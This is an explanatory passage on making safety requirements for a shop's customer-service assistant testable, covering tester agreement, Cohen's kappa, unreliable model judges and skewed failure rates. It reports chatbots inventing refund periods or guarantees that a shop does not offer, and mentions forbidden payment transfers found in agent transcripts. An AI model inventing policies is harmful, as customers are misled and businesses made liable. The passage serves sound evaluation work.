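An easy way to check a requirement is to have two testers independently mark the same 100 replies as pass or fail. The developers did this with an early draft that said, "Replies must not be harmful." Each tester failed ten replies, but they agreed on only four of those. They gave the same verdict on 88 of the 100 replies, compared with the 82 expected by chance if each had failed ten at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

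Using models as judges doesn't remove the problem. Uchibeke had two models read every transcript, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.77 overall but only 0.17 in one set-up. One judge found 99% of the confirmed forbidden transfers and the other found 64%. This disagreement didn't affect Uchibeke's main result, which came from the record of executed payments. Larkfield can use such records to test refunds, but not advice.

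Judges' mistakes also distort the measured failure rate, especially when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are dangerous, and a judge correctly flags 90% of the dangerous replies but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 109 replies, of which 100 are harmless, and the measured rate will be 1.1% instead of 0.1%. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can also rank systems wrongly. In their example, two systems are equally unsafe and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

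Most disagreements between Larkfield's testers concerned replies that promised customers something the shop doesn't offer, such as 60 days to return goods instead of 30. One tester passed these replies because nobody got hurt, while the other failed them because the shop might have to honour the offer. That worry is realistic, since PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invent. The developers split the draft into the promise about dangerous advice and a ninth requirement: "No reply offers a refund period, discount or guarantee that is not on the current policy page."

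Agreement between testers isn't enough to make a requirement useful. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that bad behaviour could be defined as any response containing the word "hibiscus". Two testers would agree on every reply, but the results would have nothing to do with safety. Larkfield should also ask the people a requirement protects, or someone who deals with them every day, whether they would mind the failures it describes.

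The other common sign is that nobody is responsible for a failure. When a customer demanded her 60 days, the developers said an old policy page was still in the search index, and the support manager said the model had made it up. Both explanations were plausible, and the customer waited a week. The support manager is now responsible for the ninth requirement, because the manager can act on complaints rather than only forward them, either by correcting the policy page or by switching the assistant to drafts that staff approve.
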